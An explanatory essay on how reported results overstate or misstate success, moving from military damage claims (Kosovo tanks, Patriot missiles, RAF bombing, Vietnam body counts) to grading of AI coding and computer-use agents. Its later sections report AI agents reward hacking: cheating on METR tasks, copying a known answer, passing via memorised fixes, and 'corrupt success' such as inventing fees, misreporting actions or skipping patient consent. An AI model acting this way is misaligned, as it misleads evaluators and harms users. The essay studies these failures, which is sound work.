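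The findings at Mount Pastrik are harder to explain away. American B-52 bombers had attacked Yugoslav troops there near the end of the war, and a pilot told the press in September that "quite a few vehicles were destroyed". Inspectors searched the area and found no destroyed vehicles or vehicle fragments.

### Checks that did not depend on wrecks

Another way to estimate the losses is to count the tanks that survived. NATO observers saw 220 tanks leave on trucks and transporters during the withdrawal. Estimates of the number originally in Kosovo ran from 300 to 400, so subtracting the survivors gives losses of anywhere from 80 to 180. Any tank that the observers missed would make the result too high.

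Yugoslavia also had to declare its weapons every year under an arms-control agreement. Its declared total of main battle tanks fell by only nine, from 1,025 in January 1999 to 1,016 in January 2000. Nardulli and colleagues treat this as a sign that losses were small, but warn that the declaration may not have been honest. Inspectors had found 14 wrecked tanks, five more than the declared drop, so Yugoslavia either replaced some of its losses or didn't declare them all.

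In *Attacking Fielded Forces*, Haun (2019) describes returning to Kosovo in 2010 to visit six of the places he had bombed. At one, two brothers confirmed that his missile had hit a self-propelled gun. They said it had burned to the ground and left nothing to remove, while Yugoslav or NATO troops had towed other damaged vehicles away. At another, he had attacked a barn because tank tracks led up to it and intelligence had placed tanks in the village. The tanks had left the day before the attack, and his bombs killed 60 sheep belonging to a family there.

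Haun had believed for over a decade that the strike on the barn was a success. He calls a pilot's report "at best an informed guess" unless better sensors or someone on the ground can confirm it. His two detailed cases can't establish an error rate, and he describes his evidence as anecdotal. The cases show that the Air Force was right about some missing wrecks, and that a careful, experienced pilot could still be wrong.

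The number of tanks NATO destroyed was probably much closer to 26 than to 93. Nardulli and colleagues worked for the US Army, which had an interest in showing the limits of air power, but Lambeth worked for the Air Force and called the effort against troops in the field "essentially a failure". No one knows how many other tanks NATO damaged.

The tank count was also a poor proxy for what NATO wanted. Troops could burn a village with rifles and a stolen car. General Joseph Ralston, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the tank "irrelevant" to ethnic cleansing. Haun adds that an air force might destroy very few tanks if the enemy feared it enough to keep them hidden.

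### The Patriot missile

During the Gulf War of 1991, the US Army used Patriot missiles to defend Saudi Arabia and Israel against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles. On 15 February, President George H. W. Bush told workers at the Patriot factory that the missile had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it had engaged. The Army later claimed a success rate of about 80% in Saudi Arabia and 50% in Israel, and in April 1992 it lowered these figures to about 70% and 40%.

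Part of the fall came from the word "intercepted". An Army general told Congress it meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky. The danger to people below depended on whether the Scud's warhead still exploded when it landed. A Patriot could hit a Scud's body or push it off course and still leave the warhead intact.

The General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, reviewed the evidence later in 1992 and titled its report *Data Does Not Exist to Conclusively Say How Well Patriot Performed*. The Army had high confidence that it had destroyed the warhead in about a quarter of the engagements. The auditors found the strongest kind of evidence in only about 9% of engagements. In those cases, recovered Scud debris contained Patriot fragments, or radar showed debris in the air just after the Patriot exploded.

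The auditors graded the evidence for each engagement, and a Scud could break up without anyone recording it. The 9% is a minimum for the same reason as the 26 wrecks in Kosovo, although radar data and fragments can also mislead. Some critics mistook the 9% for the Patriot's true success rate.

Theodore Postol and George Lewis, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined television footage of the engagements and found almost no sign of a destroyed warhead. In many clips, the Patriot exploded well away from the Scud, which continued towards the ground. They concluded that the success rate was very low and might have been zero.

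Defenders of the Patriot, including an engineer at Raytheon, its manufacturer, objected that news cameras could not measure how close a Patriot came to its target. American television recorded 30 frames a second. A Scud falling at two kilometres a second travels more than 60 metres between frames, and a Patriot's warhead acts within a few thousandths of a second, so the camera could easily have missed the crucial moment. A flat picture also doesn't show how far apart two objects are along the line of sight.

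These objections are strong against claims of a visible near miss of 20 metres. They are weaker against misses of several hundred metres, or against film of a Scud's warhead exploding on the ground. Because video hides depth, it can also make a miss look closer than it was. A more serious limit is that camera crews filmed whatever they could see from their hotels and studios, so nobody can safely apply the success rate in their footage to every engagement. The video is good evidence against a success rate anywhere near 41 out of 42, but it can't prove that the true rate was zero.

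### Photographs from British bombers

By the summer of 1941, the Royal Air Force had been bombing Germany at night for over a year and judged the results largely by what its crews reported. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, asked D. M. Butt, a civil servant, to check these reports. Some bombers carried a camera that photographed the ground by the light of a flash bomb when the crew released its bombs. Butt compared more than 600 of these photographs, from 100 raids in June and July, with the crews' reports.

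He used a lenient standard, counting an aircraft as having reached its target if it came within five miles, an area of nearly 79 square miles. Only one in three of the aircraft whose crews had reported attacking the target met that standard. The share was two in three over the French ports and one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, where haze and anti-aircraft guns made navigation much harder. It was two in five with a full moon and one in fifteen with a new moon.

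Even these figures overstated the bombers' success, because they left out the crews who admitted that they had not attacked the target, about a third of all those sent. With those crews included, only about one aircraft in five got within five miles of the target. Five miles was also a loose standard, since a bomb that lands four miles from a factory does it no harm.

Senior officers at Bomber Command found the report hard to believe. One objected that the lack of a photograph of the target did not prove that the crew had failed to attack it. He was right about individual aircraft, since a camera could go off at the wrong moment, but only an enormous number of such accidents could have made good bombing look like a success rate of one in ten. Cherwell thought the figures might be inexact but were still striking. Churchill sent the report to the head of the air force and told him that it needed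 urgent attention.

The crews could have been honestly mistaken. They had flown for hours in the dark, steering by compass and estimated wind, and had seen fires where they expected the target to be.

### The body count in Vietnam

American commanders in Vietnam rarely held the ground they took, so they could not use it to measure progress. They relied heavily on the number of enemy dead instead. Troops counted bodies after a fight and reported the total to headquarters, which used it to compare units and judge their commanders. An officer had perhaps six months in command to prove himself, and a high count could help his career. Some units also gave soldiers extra leave for high counts.

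Douglas Kinnard, a retired general who became a political scientist, surveyed the Army generals who had held commands in the Vietnam War. *The War Managers* (1977) reports that 61% of those who replied said units often inflated the body count, and only 2% thought it a valid measure of progress. One general blamed the exaggeration on the intense interest in the figures from the Secretary of Defense and the commander in Vietnam, a firsthand account of Goodhart's law. The survey didn't measure how large the exaggeration was, and the generals had some reason to disown the statistics of a war they had lost.

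The weapons captured in a campaign called Speedy Express provide a rare check on its reported kills. Between December 1968 and May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division reported killing 10,899 enemy fighters in the Mekong Delta, south-west of Saigon. It captured 748 weapons, about one for every 15 reported deaths. The division explained that helicopters had killed many of the fighters at night and from a distance, that guerrillas often had no weapon of their own, and that guns sank in the canals and rice fields. All of that surely happened, but some of the guns were missing because many of the dead were civilians who had never carried one.

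The Army's Inspector General looked into the campaign in 1972 and concluded that nobody could establish the exact number of civilian casualties, but that there may have been between 5,000 and 7,000. Casualties include the wounded, so that figure can't be subtracted from the body count. It still suggests that more careful counting would not have fixed the problem, because a soldier could report the exact number of bodies in front of him and still include farmers. The pressure for a high count distorted the reports, and critics of the division's commander charged that it also encouraged troops to shoot people they had not identified.

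### Evidence, access, time and independence

Butt's check was the best of these, although he never visited a German target. The camera recorded where the aircraft was at the moment of the claim, before anybody could tow away a wreck or forget what they had seen. This physical evidence didn't depend on the crew's opinion. Butt also worked outside Bomber Command and had nothing to gain from a good result.

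Unlike Butt, the inspectors in Kosovo could examine the strike sites in person. But they arrived so late that an empty crater could mean either that the strike had missed or that troops had since removed the damaged tank. The delay was more likely to lower the count of hits than to raise it, because troops can remove a wreck but have little reason to bring one. If NATO had had troops there to inspect each site a day after the strike, they could have settled most of the argument about drag marks.

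Corley's team had fresher evidence because it had pictures taken soon after many strikes, but the team belonged to the air force whose bombing it was judging. Its conclusions could still be right, but that connection makes it matter more that the team chose to accept claims with one supporting source, which was sometimes a flash. In Vietnam, the units that gained from a high count usually also controlled the site and decided which of the dead were soldiers.

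Even the independent auditors who reviewed the Patriot missile could not determine how often it had worked, because nobody had collected enough data during the Scud attacks.

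## When an AI agent passes the automated tests, has it done the task?

An AI agent's work stays in a file, so reviewers can examine it months later in the same state that the automated grader scored. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026. Those that reviewed code that had passed its tests rejected much of it, and those that reviewed recorded failures found that some of the work was correct.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

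SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, is probably the best-known benchmark for coding agents. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users of these projects report faults in written "issues". To fix a fault, a programmer proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, and one of the project's maintainers decides whether to merge it into the official version. Each SWE-bench task is based on an issue that people have already resolved in this way. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it was before the repair, and has to write a patch.

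SWE-bench Verified scores an agent's patch with two sets of tests that the agent can't see, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The first set fails on the original code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The second set passes both before and after the human repair, and catches patches that break something else. A patch counts as a success only if every test passes. The tests come from the original pull request, so their writers usually meant them to check one particular change, not to recognise every possible repair.

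OpenAI found that many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair. In 2024 it had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then widely used this version to report their models' progress.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, compared automated tests with human review in a small study in August 2025. Its *Research Update* covers 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Human programmers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each issue. An agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of its attempts. METR's staff read 15 of the agent's patches and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood.

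Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. One of the four still got the core function wrong, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own, which both projects require. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed, about a third of the time the whole job originally took. The agent had done useful work, but someone still had to complete it. However, four patches are a tiny sample, and the people judging them did not maintain the projects.

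METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) dealt with both weaknesses. ("PRs" are pull requests.) Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches and 47 human ones. Two worked on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one on pytest (a testing tool). Together they covered 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The AI patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The human patches were the fixes the projects had originally merged.

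METR did not tell the reviewers who had written each patch. The reviewers accepted each patch or requested changes, as they would in their normal work, and gave their main reason. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any, and it removed debugging files that the agents had left behind. Both choices favoured the agents. All but 31 of the AI patches had passed SWE-bench's tests. In its main results, METR assumed that a maintainer would reject any patch that had failed those tests.

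The automated score was on average 34.9 percentage points higher than the share of attempts that the maintainers would have merged. The gap was 24.2 points after METR adjusted for how often the same maintainers rejected human patches. These gaps imply that about 58 of every 100 attempts passed the tests, and that the maintainers would have merged about 23, or 33 after the adjustment.

METR found a gap in all three projects. After adjustment, the gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the largest gap may reflect that person's standards as much as the project's.

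### Dividing by the human baseline

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, although the projects had previously merged all of them. METR took this as a measure of how much maintainers' decisions vary, and divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% merge rate therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The automated scores stay the same, because all the human patches pass the tests.

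The division gives exactly the right answer if reviewers reject 32% of good patches, whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one (a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 100% in the counting identity). But reviewers probably accept some bad patches. The maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, and the division raises this to 58%. If they wrongly accepted one in ten bad patches, the correct figure would be about 51%.

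The 68% is also uncertain because it rests on only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate could easily be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. There would still be a gap of about 16 points if the rate were 55%, and about 30 points if it were 81%.

The reviewers may have recognised some of the human patches, because the patches are now part of the code they maintain. If that made them more lenient, the baseline is too high, which makes the adjusted gap too large.

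The adjusted figure is the better one to quote, because the unadjusted figure counts many rejections as agent failures when human work would have received them too. The adjustment still doesn't make the comparison between humans and agents fair, and METR doesn't claim that it does. Human programmers usually revise a pull request after a maintainer comments on it, while the agents had a single attempt.

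### What the maintainers objected to

Some patches that passed the tests did not fix the issue, and others fixed it but broke something else. Almost anyone would count both as false positives. The maintainers also rejected patches for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Such a patch may work today, but maintainers will have to work with its code for years.

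The mix of objections changed from model to model, and test scores alone would not show most of these changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to solve the problem. Claude Opus 4's merge rate was barely higher than 3.7 Sonnet's, but on many issues where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Opus 4 failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models.

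The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable. When METR counted every patch that was more than 80% of the way as mergeable, the unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8. Patches that needed only finishing touches therefore explain part of the gap, but not most of it.

The choice of grader has an even larger effect on METR's "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when the tests graded its work and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. Both numbers are rough because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length, so METR had to extrapolate.

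The evidence that the gap between automated scores and merge rates is growing is weak. Automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted merge rates (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1), which is indistinguishable from zero.

The study has other limits. The maintainers worked without the automated checks that normally run on every pull request, and the issues were old. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. METR also took the agents' patches from runs by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that an upgrade to the test setup in February 2026 raised scores significantly. METR used runs from before the upgrade, and guesses that the old setup lowered both measures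 about equally.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of METR's blinded review with models from 2026. The closest thing is FrontierCode, a 150-task benchmark released in June 2026 by Cognition, which sells a coding agent. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, it grades patches with hidden tests and with criteria that maintainers wrote, including style and the project's conventions. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that even the most capable models struggle with it, and that its false positive rate is 81% lower than that of the rival benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The models' difficulty suggests that they still write code that maintainers would reject. But FrontierCode's tasks are meant to be hard, so a low score doesn't show how often code that passes tests would fail to be merged. *SWE-Gate* (2026) similarly turns maintainers' review comments into tests, for 303 tasks from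 75 projects, and scores them separately from the tests of whether the code works.

### Tests that reject correct patches

METR had assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues. It found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch, which suggests that such false negatives matter little.

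OpenAI's audit of February 2026 covered 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any that they flagged. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair doesn't need. For example, one issue in pylint, a program that checks Python code, is a request for better diagrams. The tests for it import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. An agent that solves the problem with a function of a different name will fail.

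In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. For example, one pull request to sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three faults. The description given to the agent covers only one of them, but the tests check for all three. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only 138 of the 500 problems and picked ones that a strong model often failed. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The 16% is a minimum, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

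The two findings conflict less than they seem. OpenAI counted faulty problems, and a test that requires a function name the problem never mentions is faulty even if the patch it rejects is also wrong. METR asked whether a maintainer would have merged the particular patches that failed. Its 31 patches were a convenience sample from three projects, and the models it studied were often weaker than o3's successors, so they also failed many fair problems.

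As models improve, false negatives make up a larger share of their recorded failures. Suppose that 80 of 500 problems have tests that no reasonable patch can pass. A model that solves half of the 420 fair problems fails 290 problems in total, and bad tests account for 28% of those failures. A model that solves 95% of the fair problems fails 101, 79% of them because of bad tests. A benchmark that is good enough to rank mediocre models can therefore be nearly useless for the best ones.

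Some models pass the unfair tests anyway. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. The original repairs are public, and every frontier model that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of them, or the exact wording of some issues, from memory. Passing this way is poor evidence that the agent could handle a new fault. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

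In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI then had them reviewed in two ways:

| Reviewers | Tasks judged broken | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision | 200 | 27.4% |
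| Software engineers, five per task | 249 | 34.1% |

The engineers and the agents also disagreed about what was wrong. Their categories overlapped in 74% of the cases that the agents had flagged. The largest difference was over tests that check too little, so that an incomplete repair can pass. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. The engineers looked only at the 286 flagged tasks, so the audit would have missed faults in any task that the filter didn't flag.

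OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. The best models already pass 80.3% of all the tasks, so if 30% are broken, these models must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. The tests may have been lax, or the models may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the answer. Adding 30 points to a model's score to make up for the broken tasks would therefore be wrong. Some of the faults lower scores and others raise them, and the audit doesn't show which effect is larger.

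OpenAI has an obvious interest in blaming its models' failures on the tests. But it also published evidence against its own models' successes and retracted its own advice, so the audits are hard to dismiss as excuses. Datacurve, which was promoting a competing benchmark, also criticised SWE-bench Pro. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reported in May 2026 that Datacurve claimed the graders had given the wrong verdict on about a third of the trials it reviewed. Datacurve counted individual attempts and OpenAI counted tasks, so this figure doesn't confirm OpenAI's 30%.

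### Agents that click and type

Computer-use agents operate ordinary websites and desktop programs by clicking and typing. Scripts often grade them by checking the agent's final answer, the web address it ended on or the state of the machine. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checked 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures against the screenshots and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, with a margin of error from 10.4% to 22.0%.

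| Benchmark | Failures checked | Agent had done the task | Task was broken | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench (the open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

One WebArena agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the scoring script marked it as a failure. An OSWorld task required an agent to display the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for somewhere to eat met a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep machines out. Most of the benchmarks supplied only about 23 runs, so the rates for individual benchmarks are very rough.

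The human checkers disagreed fairly often. Two AI models labelled all 150 runs, and two groups of people independently labelled 104 of them, including every run on which the AI models had disagreed. The two human groups gave the same label 86% of the time, and their agreement was 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One group judged 20.2% of the 104 verdicts to be wrong, and the other 13.5%. The 104 runs were deliberately the harder cases, so agreement on all 150 would probably have been higher.

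Dong and colleagues checked no recorded successes, so their audit can't show whether the benchmarks' overall scores are too low. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, looked at errors in both directions. They compared three verifiers, which are AI systems that read the record of a run and judge whether the agent succeeded, with human labels. The results below come from 106 runs by a small Microsoft agent called Fara-7B, labelled by outside annotators:

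| Verifier | Real failures it passed | Real successes it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | 60% | 12% |
| WebJudge | 40% | 12% |
| Universal Verifier | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier, which the team designed, writes a list of criteria from the task alone, then finds the screenshots most relevant to each criterion. It rarely passes a run that people would call a failure, but it rejects nearly a third of the real successes. On the team's internal set of 140 runs, it passed only 1% of real failures. The outside set is the better test because the team had spent three weeks improving the verifier against the internal one.

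A stronger AI model is not enough to fix a grader. Switching WebVoyager's judge to the newer GPT-5.2 mostly made it stricter. On the internal set, the share of real failures that it passed fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of real successes that it rejected rose from 24% to 44%.

Human labels are also an unreliable standard here. The outside annotators agreed with each other at 0.53 to 0.57 on whether the agent had succeeded, and the Universal Verifier agreed with their combined verdict at 0.58. After reading the verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues think the verifier's reasoning revealed failures that the annotators had missed. That is plausible, since a mistake may be visible in only one screenshot of a long run, but some annotators may have deferred to the verifier because its reasoning sounded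 confident.

It is often hard to decide what counts as success. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table through one website, and the agent books the same table through another. Rosset and colleagues decided that most users would be satisfied, but that users would not forgive an agent that bought an unrequested warranty along with a product. They reviewed 30 runs that annotators for an earlier benchmark had marked as successful, and under these rules they would have called eight of them failures.

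To see how much the definition matters, they had the Universal Verifier score runs in two ways. The process score asks whether the agent did its work well, and forgives it for obstacles such as a login page or a sold-out product. The outcome score asks whether the user got what they wanted. For runs by an agent based on GPT-5, the success rates were:

| Benchmark | Its own grader | Process | Outcome |
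|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 90.6% | 79.4% | 71.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 62.0% | 64.9% | 48.6% |
| WebTailBench | 62.5% | 63.5% | 39.9% |

On Online-Mind2Web, the score from the benchmark's own grader is about three points too low as a measure of how well the agent worked, and 13 points too high as a measure of how often users got what they asked for. Both comparisons use the same runs and grader, so the error changes sign only because the outcome being measured is different.

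The two graders also agreed less on process than the totals suggest. They gave different verdicts on about a third of the individual Online-Mind2Web runs, but their errors happened to nearly cancel out in the totals. The outcome figures may be somewhat too low, given how many real successes the Universal Verifier rejected in the human-labelled runs.

### Submitted, passed, merged

A company that uses coding agents on its own software seldom has a trustworthy test ready for each new fault. Mehta argues that it will therefore tend to track whether the agent submitted a patch. In Mehta's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were nearly equal by that measure, submitting patches on 97% and 100% of their runs. But Claude passed the tests on 65% of its runs, far more often than GPT-5. Meta's Llama 4 submitted a patch on 99% of its runs and passed on 18%.

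Multiplying Mehta's rates by METR's would give a poor estimate of how many submitted patches a maintainer would merge, because the studies used different tasks and only some of the same models.

A maintainer's decision to merge is also a proxy if the goal is software that works better. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents had written to make programs faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, nine either did not significantly speed up the main task or slowed it down. Nearly half of the 30 changed what the program did on inputs their tests did not cover. Most of the tests that came with the merged changes also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not show that the changes helped.

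Such tests matter more as agents increasingly use AI-written tests to decide whether a patch is finished. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for AI-written tests from 619 tasks and 82,579 candidate patches. They point out that tests that fail on the faulty program and pass on the official repair may still accept a wrong patch or reject a right one.

Passing the tests and being good enough to merge are therefore different targets, and neither is the right measure for every use. A company that expects to maintain its software for ten years should care about the clumsy code that METR's reviewers rejected, so the test score is much too high for its purposes. The maintainers' merge rate is probably too low for someone who needs a script to rename 4,000 photographs once, because ugly code does them no harm.

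## How far does a score move when only the counting rule changes?

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning how long a software task the model could handle. The same set of runs gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model had cheated (METR, 2026).

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which a model has a 50% success rate. To find it, METR times experts on a range of software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gives OpenAI's o3 a horizon of around 110 minutes of expert time, regardless of how long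 o3 itself took.

### Three ways to count a cheating run

METR says a model cheats if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

| How METR treated cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
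| Counted them as failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Discarding the disputed runs can bias the estimate. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at day-long tasks. It solves four honestly, fails six honestly and cheats on ten. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% if the evaluator discards those ten runs. The 40% is a fair estimate of the model's honest ability only if it would have solved about four of those ten tasks without cheating. A model that cheats mainly when it is stuck would have solved fewer, so 40% would be too high.

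Discarding runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most useful for estimating the horizon. It had little evidence from tasks of that length for estimating where the curve crosses 50%, which probably explains why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. The highest is far outside the range where its tasks give reliable measurements. The lowest depends on how well METR detects cheating, since any cheating it misses counts as success. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so different wording could change the same model's horizon. In January, METR (2026) had put its error bars at roughly a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. Changing the rule for counting cheating moved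 the estimate by a factor of more than 20.

The 11.3-hour figure is the most useful one for someone who wants work done, because a run that cheated did not deliver the work. It is less reassuring to an evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication, and METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

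### Reward hacking

The cheating that METR describes is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. An evaluator can identify it without knowing what the system intended, or even whether the system broke a rule.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in the AutoLab benchmark that involved finding an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. The best known design was already public. An agent wrote it down and received full marks, though the record showed no sign that it had searched for a design itself. The result therefore gave no evidence that the agent could have discovered the design.

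Shao and colleagues ask three questions before they call a score misleading. Did the test make a shortcut available? Did the agent use it? Did the grader give credit for the result? An agent that opens a file containing the answers but doesn't use them has not inflated its score. They measure the inflation as a simple difference:

G = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it

Where the team had scores both with and without the shortcut, the gap between them (G) ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a gap of 1.00 means the agent got full marks with the shortcut and nothing without it. These cases all involved a shortcut, so the range doesn't show how much reward hacking inflates benchmark scores in general. The team examined 2,385 records from 15 benchmarks and reported evidence of reward hacking in 67.0% of the records from the Frontier Science benchmark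 and in 66.7% of AutoLab's tasks. An AI model made the initial judgments, which the team then checked against the records.

Applying METR's usual rule amounts to assuming that the score would have been zero without the shortcut. Rerunning the task with the shortcut removed would test that assumption, but it takes more work than rescoring the original run.

### The right result by the wrong route

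An agent can also reach the correct end state while violating the required procedure. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls this "corrupt success". For example, an airline's agent might change the right booking after telling the customer about a fee that doesn't exist. A grader that checks only the bookings would pass this.

Cao and colleagues, of the travel technology company Amadeus, tested three models on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers of an airline or an online shop. The team counted a τ-bench success only if the agent also met six conditions. It had to follow company policy, describe that policy accurately, do what it claimed to have done, report data correctly, respect the customer's stated wishes and answer the customer's questions.

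| Model | Shop: benchmark's rule | Shop: with six conditions | Airline: benchmark's rule | Airline: with six conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the type of task. The stricter rule also changed the ranking. On the shop tasks, Mistral's model did better than Kimi under the benchmark's rule but worse under the stricter one.

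GPT-5 judged whether the agents had met the conditions, although it was also one of the models under test. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline cases that it had marked as corrupt and confirmed about 95% of them, which is good evidence that most of the reported violations were real. Their check doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed, or whether it judged its own work more leniently.

The seriousness of the violations is harder to judge, because an agent that grants a forbidden refund and one that leaves a question unanswered both score zero. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk.

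The choice of rules matters even more in *Willful Disobedience* (2026), which examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had earned a perfect score on a successor to τ-bench. The model broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of them (83%). But one rule forbade writing to the customer and using a tool in the same message, and the model broke that rule in 128 of the 140 runs in the wider set. Few customers would care about this, so the 83% is a poor measure of how often the model did harm.

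The violations in *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, are more worrying. Agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one rule in 254 of those 921. Counting all 921 as successes gives a success rate of 46.7%, and excluding the 254 that broke a rule lowers it to 33.8%. In 164 of those 254 runs, the agent lacked a permission it needed. Across the whole test, 82% of the permission failures concerned the patient's consent.

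### Credit for unfinished work

A grader must also decide what to do with a job that an agent has nearly finished. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim, that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and the grader checks how many the agent has satisfied by the end. The benchmark reports two scores, which *RSIAgent* (2026) writes out as formulas. If s is the agent's score on a task, from 0 to 1, and N is the number of tasks:

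Partial score = 100 × (sum of s over all tasks) ÷ N

Binary score = 100 × (number of tasks where s = 1) ÷ N

An agent that scores 0.9 on every task has a partial score of 90 and a binary score of 0. An agent that completes 20% of the tasks perfectly and scores 0 on the rest gets 20 on both.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% with partial credit and 20.6% without, which implies that it earned about 43% of the credit, on average, on the tasks it failed to finish. Partial credit is useful to a developer, who needs to distinguish an agent that misses a final check from one that never starts. It is much less useful to someone who needs the whole task finished, such as an employee waiting for an expense claim to be paid. A score of 54.8% also does not mean that the agent saved its user 54.8% of the work, because the user would have to find out which parts were wrong. On the longest tasks, which take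 people more than 163 minutes, none of the models in the benchmark's comparison finished a single task, even though partial scores remained high.

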